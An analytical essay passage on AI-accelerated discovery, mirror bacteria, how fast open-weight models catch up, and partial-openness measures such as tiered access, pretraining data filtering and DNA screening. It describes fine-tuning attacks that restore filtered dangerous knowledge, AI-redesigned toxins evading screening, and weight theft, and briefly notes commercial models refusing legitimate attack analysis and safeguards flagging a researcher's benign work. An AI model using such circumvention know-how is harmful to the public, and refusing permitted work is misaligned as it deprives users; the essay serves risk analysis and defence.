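Beyond known pathogens, the broader worry is that AI will speed up discovery in general and that some of the discoveries will be terrible. Developers claimed many AI discoveries in 2026, and disputes over these claims were usually about how much humans had contributed.

In February OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a project in which GPT-5 helped design more than 36,000 experiments and a robotic laboratory carried them out. The project aimed to make a standard test protein more cheaply, and it cut the cost to $422 per gram from the previous record of $698. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Buntz (2026) reports that people chose the problem and set GPT-5's limits. The largest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access and data-analysis tools, but the team also improved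 two of the biological ingredients at the same time. By then GPT-5 could also read the paper describing the record it was trying to beat.

According to Reuters, Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If Claude needed that work, the discovery is evidence that AI can speed up expert research, but not that someone without specialists' help could have done the same.

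Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also claims that the models solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Theoretical physics needs no laboratory, so AI may make much faster progress there than in biology. A search for a destructive technology would also be harder to notice if it required only calculation rather than years of experiments.

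AI agents are still weak at choosing what to do next in experimental science. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had made a decision, and asked them to make that decision. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint helped, which suggests that they had the necessary knowledge but didn't see when to apply it.

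The test comes from a company that works on AI for biology. It counts the laboratory's actual decision as correct, though another choice might sometimes have been as good. Even so, the result fits the Ginkgo project, where people set the direction and AI worked out the details. A malicious expert could supply the same direction, but a beginner probably couldn't.

There is therefore considerable evidence that AI speeds up discovery, especially when it works with skilled people. But none of these discoveries is a weapon, and they provide no evidence of how many destruction-dominant technologies exist to be found. The best place to look for that evidence is a danger that scientists identified without AI.

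### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth uses one form of each of its main building blocks. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has built, would be artificial organisms made from the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 biologists published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They included two Nobel laureates and several people who had previously worked towards mirror life. Some of the biologists wrote in Think Global Health that the group thought mirror bacteria could become possible within 10 to 30 years. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape many of the body's defences. The biologists feared harm to animals and plants as well as people. Zimmer (2024), reporting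 the warning in the New York Times, described a possible unstoppable pandemic, devastating crop losses and the collapse of ecosystems.

If they are right, mirror bacteria would meet two of the conditions for destruction-dominance, great harm and no affordable defence. They don't meet the other condition, because creating the first such organism would be extremely complicated and expensive. But bacteria multiply, so once somebody had made one, others with a sample would not need to repeat the work. Better AI might also make it cheaper to create the first one.

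Not everyone accepts the timetable. *MIT Technology Review*'s *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026) quotes Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, who says that creating mirror organisms is "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. Some mirror-image molecules could be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down more slowly. Nobody has tested the predicted harm, so mirror life remains a serious but unconfirmed candidate for a destruction-dominant technology.

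The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who gave the warning don't believe anybody is now trying to make mirror bacteria, and that several scientific institutions have held meetings about the risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an emerging consensus among leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Open discussion helped here because they were still years away and the warning gave nobody an immediate way to make them.

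The Carnegie Endowment also points out that mirror bacteria seem to have few benefits, whereas nuclear weapons gave countries a strategic advantage. Giving up something nearly useless is much easier than giving up a technology that might cure diseases or win wars. Scientists' restraint over mirror bacteria is therefore only weak evidence that they would hold back if the rewards were large.

Mirror life also provided a rare test of whether AI can reveal an unknown danger. Before the report became public, the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked trained biologists to predict what would happen if someone released mirror bacteria. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), he found that ten people using Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than two using only web search. But the model reasoned well when guided by one of the report's authors, who already knew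 what to look for. The groups were tiny and the model is now old. The result suggests that AI might first help people who already suspect a threat, then experts who don't, and finally people with no training. No published test shows whether current models can help the last two groups.

### How many people would want to use it

Terrorism researchers long thought that few attackers wanted to kill as many people as possible. In 1975 Brian Jenkins of RAND wrote that terrorists wanted a lot of people watching rather than a lot of people dead. He revised this after al-Qaeda and others showed that some groups wanted both. Most violent groups still have political aims that a global catastrophe would ruin, so their record is weak evidence about the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would cause such a catastrophe even if it destroyed them too.

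Airline pilots already have the ability to commit mass murder, so their record gives a rough idea of how often individuals use such an ability. In 2015 Andreas Lubitz deliberately crashed a Germanwings plane, killing himself and the 149 other people on board. Investigators have attributed about half a dozen airliner crashes since 1980 to a pilot's deliberate action, though some of these findings are disputed. If there were on average about 200,000 airline pilots over those 40-odd years, that is about one case per 1.3 million pilot-years.

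This is close to the one-in-a-million yearly chance in the earlier risk model, but the agreement may be partly luck. The number of pilots is approximate, and airlines screen them for mental illness, so the rate in the general population could be higher. It could also be far lower for a weapon that takes months to prepare, because many such crimes seem to depend on a temporary crisis. And somebody willing to kill a planeload of people may not want to kill everyone. There is good support for the premise that a few people would commit mass murder if it were easy, but it is much harder to show that they would knowingly destroy civilisation, though this is plausible.

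### What Aum Shinrikyo managed to do

People with the will to kill on a large scale have usually lacked the ability. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect whose leader foretold an apocalypse, had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. It tried several times in the early 1990s to attack people with biological agents, but is not known to have killed anyone with them. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria over part of Tokyo, but the strain was a harmless one used in vaccines. Its chemical attacks were deadlier. It used the nerve agent sarin to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995, where thousands more were injured.

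The usual lesson is that resources and determination aren't enough. Richard Danzig, Marc Sageman and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the sect for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and stressed how much its efforts had depended on hands-on skill. They also compared the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded, so one failed programme doesn't show that the next will fail.

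It also doesn't show how a similar group would do with good AI. A capable adviser might have caught some of the sect's mistakes, but secrecy limited whom its members could ask. An open-weight model on a private computer would largely remove that limit. But advice wouldn't have replaced practical skill, and the 2025 trial suggests that beginners often struggle even when they are given a laboratory.

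*Who Should We Fear More* (2020), by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, explains why the number of steps matters. Suppose a beginner has a 50 per cent chance of completing each step and an expert has a 90 per cent chance. With ten independent steps, the beginner succeeds about 0.1 per cent of the time and the expert about 35 per cent. Even if beginners outnumber experts a hundred to one and each person is equally likely to try, experts cause about 78 per cent of the disasters. With three steps, beginners cause about 94 per cent of them.

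AI could change who is dangerous by removing steps or making each one easier. If it raised the beginner's chance at every step from 50 to 70 per cent, an increase of 1.4 times, the chance of completing all ten would rise about 29 times. The trial showed no sign of this multiplication. Using a model, Hong and colleagues estimated an improvement of only about 1.3 times for the three central tasks together. Helping with nine steps also achieves little if the tenth remains nearly impossible, for example because the attacker can't get a necessary material.

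Recent cases fit the expectation that skilled people will be the first to pose a threat. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one case involved a foreign military laboratory. The company hasn't shown that these scientists were making weapons. It can also see only its own customers, so its figures would leave out anyone doing the same work with downloaded weights.

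## How long access to advanced AI can be restricted

Anthropic can block such scientists only until they can download an equally capable model. A developer that keeps its model private therefore gains the time others need to rediscover the methods, copy the model's behaviour or steal the weights. The value of the restriction depends on how long that takes and what people do in the meantime.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

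Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's test score and finding the first closed model that reached it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

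For cyberattacks alone, the lag looks somewhat longer. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for two Chinese models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI is less confident in the second comparison because it rests on fewer tests. It also warns that its results don't cover other abilities, such as biology.

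The measured lag depends a lot on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on AISI's short tasks, but America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the same model about eight months behind overall (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

Later figures show no clear trend. A summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model in October, six to seven months behind on cyber abilities. For general tests, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leader on 3 December, was 93 days behind, counting from Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.1, whose score it matched, on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American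 open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

A model's scores on general tests can be a poor guide to its dangerous abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on important tests. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described this as a sign of how quickly the lead could shrink. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's cyber abilities were significantly below those of the newest leading models.

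All these figures measure the lag from the date a closed model became available to customers. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company shows a private model to defenders before selling access, the defenders have longer than the published lag to prepare.

### How quickly training gets cheaper

Even if nobody published any weights, more and more groups could afford to train a model with a given ability. Better training methods and data improve algorithmic efficiency, which is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of computing, so reaching the same level takes less computing each year.

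Estimates of this improvement disagree widely. A commonly used figure is about 3 times a year, another is about 6, and some recent ones run from 16 to 60. Suppose a model with a dangerous ability costs $100 million to train today. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year and chip prices stay the same, the cost falls to $1 million after

ln(100) ÷ ln(*g*) years.

The table also shows how long it takes to reach $1,000, which many individuals could pay.

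| Yearly improvement | Years until $1 million | Years until $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.8 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different models and tests. The lowest comes mostly from older models, judged by how well they predicted text, and the higher ones from newer models judged on harder problems. Comparisons between individual models are also hard to interpret. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on the index, and Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi took about one-eleventh as much computing to train. At face value, that is faster progress than the highest estimate in the table. But the computing figure for GPT-5 is speculative, OpenAI may have used more computing than it needed, and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, may have had help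 from other companies' models. Such help would reduce the computing needed to catch up, but not to reach a new level first.

The example leaves out several obstacles. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that AI companies spend most of their computing on experiments, not on the final training run. A group with exactly $1 million could train the model only if it already knew how, and it would also need skilled staff and good data. Some improvements save more computing in large training runs than in small ones, so a poor group may not get the full benefit. And if companies keep their best methods secret, outsiders' costs will fall more slowly than the companies' costs.

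Other omissions make the example too reassuring. Chips get cheaper, so the cost falls faster, although export controls can make chips more expensive for some buyers. More importantly, a richer developer may publish the weights first.

### Theft, imitation and rediscovery

Theft could eliminate the delay. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on an inexpensive disk. A thief inside the company's network could copy it out over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Limiting all outgoing traffic from those machines to a megabyte per second would stretch this to more than eleven days, giving security staff much longer to notice. The company would have to maintain such defences against every government and criminal group that wants the model. A government that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, so theft doesn't necessarily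 give everyone access. Such a theft would increase the risk from lone attackers much less than publication would, though defenders might not know that an enemy had the model.

Ideas spread even without theft. Researchers talk to each other and change employers, and a successful product shows everyone else what is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, with little public information about how it worked. Within months of OpenAI's first model that reasons through problems step by step, several other companies had built their own. A competitor that knows the method may still need another three months for a new training run, and the leaders also improve during that time.

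A follower can also learn from the leader's closed model by sending it many questions and training its own model to produce similar answers, a method usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), whereas about 4 billion were enough to pass much of one DeepSeek model's reasoning ability to smaller models.

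The smaller models didn't learn everything equally well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97 per cent on mathematics problems and 72 per cent on difficult science questions. The smallest model trained on its answers scored 84 per cent in mathematics but only 34 per cent in science. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a follower get by with several times less computing power, but not ten times less.

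Distillation is a problem for anyone who offers a model to the public but keeps its weights private, because every answer reveals a little of what the weights contain. A company can look for customers who ask suspiciously many questions, and it can hide the model's intermediate reasoning. Refusing dangerous requests also leaves fewer dangerous answers to copy. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on cyberattacks, though nobody has established this. American companies now want their government to regulate distillation, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026).

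### Developers that other governments do not restrict

A law that binds only American companies would leave Chinese ones free to continue. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. If the United States restricted its own developers without an agreement with China, it might therefore gain about seven months before a Chinese company developed the same capabilities, and that company might then publish the weights.

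The lag exists partly because Chinese companies have fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, combined. In late 2026 the American government made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu has allegedly delayed its releases as a result, and that the lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six. Raschka's three-month figure in December doesn't yet show this growth, but models released that month may have finished most of their training before the new rules had much effect.

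These lags also depend on how much the leading companies share. Followers learn from American companies' ideas and outputs, so they would probably slow down if those companies became more secretive or stopped selling access to their strongest models. Chinese developers might then take longer than seven months to match some new abilities.

A company with a strong model doesn't have to publish it. Alibaba has released many open-weight models but kept its larger Qwen 4 closed, while Amazon published Ergo's weights in December. The gap between open and closed models therefore depends on what perhaps a dozen companies choose to publish, as well as on how fast they can train models. If they all stopped publishing, the gap would grow, but a single exception would close most of it.

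### The argument that restriction is futile

Opponents of restriction therefore have a strong argument that it brings all the harms of secrecy and prevents nothing in the end. If the public will have today's best AI abilities within a year, restriction can't keep them from a patient attacker. A hostile government may have them sooner, through theft or its own research. Meanwhile, on this view, honest researchers and small companies lack these abilities, and a few large companies gain power over everyone else.

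The argument is right that a private company can't keep an ability to itself indefinitely, but it doesn't follow that a delay of a few months is useless. AISI calls this delay a "preparation time", in which defenders with the best closed models can act before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

Restricting access to an AI model for a few months can give developers time to fix their software, but they can easily waste it. Mozilla had used early access to Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in Firefox. But in October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received them, because the fixes appeared in the browser's public code before they went out in an update. The model produced attacks against six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Finding a flaw early is therefore of little use if the fix becomes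 public long before it reaches users' computers. Mozilla could shorten that interval, but a company that updates its products once a year would find this much harder.

Encryption takes longer to repair. On 30 November Anthropic said that unreleased Claude models had found an algorithm that in theory solves some of the mathematical problems behind two new encryption standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. It had shared the findings with outside cryptographers and the American government, and had tried and failed to turn the algorithm into a practical attack. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* quotes Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, who saw "little reason to keep it secret for so long" when nobody could yet use it to break into anything.

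Murray's criticism is fair if Anthropic already knew that the result was harmless in practice, but a developer may need some secrecy to find that out. If the attack had worked, encryption would have had to be replaced in a huge number of devices, which would probably take years. A four-month delay would allow a good start but wouldn't be nearly long enough to finish. Even after the replacement, an enemy who had recorded private messages beforehand could read them. *PureCipher Calls for Rethinking Encryption in the Age of AI* (New to The Street, 2026), an encryption company's press release, reports that eight large technology companies have called for a faster move to the newer standards, after American security agencies issued a statement on AI discoveries that affect encryption now in use.

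### Keeping the option of pausing

Restricting access can also give the developer time to fix its own system. Bostrom argued in 2017 that openness removes the option of pausing. If the leading developer is six months ahead when it discovers that its system behaves dangerously, it can spend up to six months on the problem and still finish first. But if it has published its methods and code all along, its rivals may be only a week behind. It then has to choose between continuing with a system it doesn't trust and letting someone less careful overtake it.

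Anthropic said in early December that it had postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. The four-month gap is between closed and open-weight models. Anthropic's closest rivals also have closed models, and some may be only weeks behind, so Anthropic could lose its place during a delay that long. Keeping weights private doesn't by itself give the leader time to pause, but it limits the number of groups that would have to agree for the leaders to pause together. Once a leading model's weights are public, people who never joined the agreement can continue to modify the model.

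Bostrom's argument also assumes that the leader would use its advantage for safety. A company might instead use the time to increase its lead or to sell a product that nobody else has. The option to pause is valuable only if the leader is willing to use it, and a leading company may have the most to lose by pausing.

### What delay achieves when there is no defence

A short delay may prevent most of the harm if people can build a defence, but otherwise it mainly postpones the harm. In the earlier risk model, a million people could use a destruction-dominant technology. With one attempt a year between them and a one-in-ten chance of success, the risk of a catastrophe within ten years was about 63 per cent. If restriction keeps the technology from nearly all of them for the first four months, and the few who have it cause no catastrophe, the ten-year risk falls to about 62 per cent. A three-year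 restriction lowers it to about 50 per cent, but afterwards the yearly risk is as high as it would have been without any delay.

If defenders use those four months to make each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the ten-year risk falls to about 9 per cent. Almost all of that reduction comes from the defence, so little of it would remain if no defence were possible.

Even then, a delay has some value, because people live longer before the catastrophe and may learn that the danger was imaginary or find an unexpected defence. But a policy can't rely on such luck. To prevent the catastrophe rather than postpone it, governments would have to use the time to establish lasting control that every country able to develop the technology accepts. The United States had four years between its first nuclear test and the Soviet Union's, and didn't get such an agreement. With AI, only months may separate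 one company's discovery from another's.

Better training methods would also weaken the agreement. Suppose governments forbid training runs above a certain size because a model that large could find a destruction-dominant technology. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, reaching the same ability would take a hundredth of the computing after 4.2 years. If it improves sixtyfold a year, that would happen after 1.1 years. Governments would have to either restrict research on training methods as well or keep lowering the limit until it eventually applied to ordinary computers.

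Restricting access would also require stopping every developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance leading models had reached a year or less earlier. If that continued, inspectors who watched only large data centres would soon miss much of what people were doing with advanced AI.

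## Proposals for partial openness

Keeping models private may gain only months, so people who want neither full openness nor a closed field have looked for other barriers. To cause a catastrophe with AI, an attacker must get a capable model, get dangerous help from it, obtain materials and equipment, and use a weapon before anyone stops them. Most proposals for partial openness try to block one of these steps.

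### Sharing some information and withholding the rest

Bostrom's distinction between kinds of openness suggests a compromise in which developers publish their safety methods and goals but keep dangerous capabilities secret. *Clopen AI*, by the AI safety researcher Krakovna (2016), applies a version of this compromise to technical information. She thinks papers and data are fairly safe to share because it is hard to rebuild a system from them. A neural network's performance depends on getting many settings right, and a paper may not be enough to reproduce it.

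Krakovna thinks that releasing all the code needed to run an AI with general, human-like ability would be extremely unsafe, but that releasing none would also be a mistake. She suggests publishing the part that defines the system's objective and withholding the part that works out how to achieve it. The public could then judge whether the objective was good.

This doesn't fully apply to today's models, because their goals come from training rather than a few lines of code. The nearest equivalents are the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe how they want their models to behave. Outsiders can criticise these documents but can't tell from them whether a model behaves as described. Krakovna's view of data also seems too relaxed now, since the right data may be what an attacker needs to teach an open-weight model something dangerous.

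Openness by type makes it harder for an attacker to build a capable model, but it also prevents outside scientists from fully reproducing a company's results. It fails if somebody else rediscovers the withheld methods, or if safety research has other uses. For example, training models on human feedback began partly as a way to make AI do what people want, and it also made chatbots much more useful and profitable. Krakovna adds that nobody can easily verify how much a company is sharing. She therefore proposes that the leading companies agree on joint guidelines, though these wouldn't affect a company that refused to join.

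### Releasing models according to tested risk

Few people in the industry want to forbid open weights altogether. Even Anthropic, which keeps its own leading models closed, opposes a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The alternative is to decide model by model. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only as far as tests show to be safe, which leads to roughly four levels of access:

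- Anyone may download the model. They expect this to remain appropriate for most models.
- Only researchers with checked credentials may download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to medical data.
- Researchers may experiment with the model in a protected environment (a sandbox) but never receive the weights.
- The model is too dangerous for any of these, and most of the world goes without it.

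Some proponents of partial openness want government AI safety institutes to set safety thresholds and test models against specific threats, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. A developer might have to present a safety case, which makes a specific claim about the release's safety, gives the evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. Because anyone can alter published weights, the evidence should cover the most dangerous version a skilled attacker could make, as well as the version the developer plans to publish.

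Without common standards, one company's caution achieves little. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, outscored Opus 4 on a combination of general tests. Those tests didn't measure whether a model could help people make such weapons, so R1 may not have been as dangerous, but DeepSeek didn't have to check.

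Common standards also require experts to agree. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from America's National Academies of Sciences and one from RAND. Both found that the work still needed considerable expertise. But the National Academies concentrated on specialised design tools, while RAND concentrated on general language models and gave a much more urgent warning. Two regulators who had each read a different report might well put the same model in different tiers.

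Leaks are a serious weakness of the tier for checked researchers. If 1,000 researchers had copies of a model, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it or having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 63 per cent. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. Sandboxes avoid this problem because the weights stay with the host. But hosts have to pay for the machines and supervise their use, and they can refuse experiments they dislike.

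Releasing models only after testing keeps dangerous ones away from most attackers and leaves harmless ones freely available, so it gives up fewer benefits than a general ban. Whether companies will accept it depends on what they get in return. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting American laboratories from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In exchange, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones but safe enough to publish, and the institute admits that this range may be narrow. A fixed schedule would also pressure evaluators to approve releases on time.

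### Giving different users different abilities

A company that runs its own model can let some customers use more of the model's abilities than others can. In September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic has released one model with two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

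Staged access lets a company block dangerous help without denying people the model's ordinary uses. The company can run separate programs that check each request and answer, or that monitor the model's internal activity for signs of a forbidden subject. It can also give defenders an ability first and extend it to others once the defenders have fixed their software.

The checks also obstruct legitimate work. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July attack, for example. O'Brien (2026), who researches ways to make open-weight models safer, writes that Fable's safeguards have begun to flag some of his own work on making training more efficient, and that he may have to use a weaker model for that work. He doesn't yet know how much this will slow him down. Advocates of open AI dislike the arrangement partly because a company that decides who counts as a trusted user gains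 power over its competitors and critics.

Screening users helps only if the company can recognise the dangerous ones. Bruce Ivins, the biodefence scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would probably have passed. Others may disguise their requests or steal a trusted user's account. Once somebody publishes an equally capable model, attackers can use that instead.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

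A developer that publishes a model's weights can't refuse requests afterwards, but it can try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from about 550 billion tokens of text.

The team trained one model on all the data and the others on data filtered to remove documents related to dangerous biology. A simple program flagged any document with at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". The stricter filter deleted every flagged document, 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In the last phase of training, a milder filter passed the flagged documents to a second program, trained to tell dangerous biology from harmless biology, and deleted about 5 per cent. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed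 for training.

The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about dangerous biology when they were not given answer options, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general ability. To simulate an attack, the team then fine-tuned the models on 300 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models learned some of the missing material but still did worse than the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

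O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very many. The attack used only about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training, and someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. The researchers think good data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, though nobody knows how much data a real attacker would need. Their documents and test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and were only harmless stand-ins for knowledge about weapons.

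Filtering also fails if the attacker supplies the missing information. The filtered models could use a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it deals with a forbidden subject, prevented this. But fine-tuning the model and then giving it the passage defeated every defence the team tried. They tested small models with multiple-choice questions, so the results don't show how well filtering would work on a leading model that can search the internet and plan a long project.

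In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that the study may have painted "a too rosy picture". When he worked on it, he thought that an attacker who could look up the missing information would gain little from a model. He has changed his mind because AI agents that run his experiments help him a great deal, even though he knows how to program. An agent could similarly help an expert who already has the dangerous facts. He now worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution when attackers can get round it.

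In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. They filtered medical text, a stand-in for dangerous material, out of a small model's training data. During training they also repeatedly adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. To predict such text as well as an unfiltered model, it then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data as a model trained with filtering alone. The choice of medicine also illustrates a drawback of removing knowledge, since a model that knows little about viruses is less useful for making vaccines as well as weapons.

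More precise methods might reduce this drawback. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents and removing whole documents can discard a lot of good text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in one part of the weights, which the developer then erases. In a test on Wikipedia articles, this removed knowledge of biology with less damage to the model's other knowledge than filtering did. The method may also handle unlabelled dangerous text better than filtering does.

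Some developers already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes the example of Evo 2, an open model of DNA that was trained without viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Fine-tuning on the missing genomes improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Many viral genomes are in public databases, so attackers may not face the shortage of data that O'Brien and colleagues hoped would slow them.

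Moonshot removed data on cyberattacks when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody had independently verified these figures. The filtered model still beat its predecessor. Filtering may work less well for cyberattacks than for biology because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept.

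### Controlling DNA and chips

An attacker with an unrestricted model may still need to buy materials such as custom DNA. Biologists routinely order it from companies, many of which compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, the company checks who the customer is and why they want it. Bostrom's proposal to leave all DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies would go further. It would be slower and less convenient for scientists, who would also have to trust the companies with details of unpublished work.

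Screening fails when a supplier doesn't do it or when the software doesn't recognise a dangerous sequence. In October 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening programs often missed them. The researchers did this on a computer and made none of the toxins. After an update, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Screening can therefore improve quickly once someone finds a gap, but a danger unrelated to any known pathogen or toxin would be much harder to catch.

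Oversight of chips can prevent the training of a dangerous model but does little about one that already runs on a personal computer. An authority that can locate chips or switch them off could also use this power against a rival country, an unwelcome company or political opponents. Requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone shuts down a data centre would reduce this danger but make it harder to act in an emergency.

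Christiano (2018), in *Surveil things, not people*, considers a future in which one person's share of humanity's resources is enough to easily destroy the world. He thinks society would need to change significantly to cope. Monitoring things rather than people, as his title suggests, could limit the harm to liberty. For example, a DNA machine might record everything it makes while its owner's conversations stay private. Most people would never notice such a system because they don't own a DNA machine.

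Watching dangerous things rather than people works best when few people own those things. If a weapon needed only kitchen equipment, watching the equipment would mean watching kitchens, which would differ little from watching people. Purchase records can also reveal a lot about a person's health, work and beliefs, so even this kind of surveillance needs limits on who can see them.

### Watching everyone

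Bostrom considers much wider surveillance for dangers that controlling materials can't stop. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. At his illustrative price of $140 per person a year, covering the world would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks it might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

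Surveillance could stop attacks before they were carried out, even if every attacker had the knowledge and materials. How well it worked would depend on how long an attack took to prepare, how visible the preparations were, and whether they looked different from harmless activity. Every country would also have to take part if one successful attack could kill billions. Bostrom compares a country that refused, even out of respect for privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

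Even small error rates would cause serious problems. Suppose 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are plotting an attack, and the system wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand and misses one plotter in a hundred. It would flag about eight million innocent people, roughly 1,000 for each plotter it caught, and miss 80 plotters. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. The system in this example would flag ten times that many, and the plotters it missed might still cause a catastrophe.

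Bostrom says that such surveillance could protect tyrants from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control everybody else. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that it would do harm even if well-meaning people ran it, it worked extremely well and the whole world had democratically agreed to it. People would be less willing to think freely or behave unusually, and might trust each other less. If the people in charge were not well-meaning, it could help them establish a totalitarian state. If it didn't work well, people would have given up their privacy for a false sense of security.

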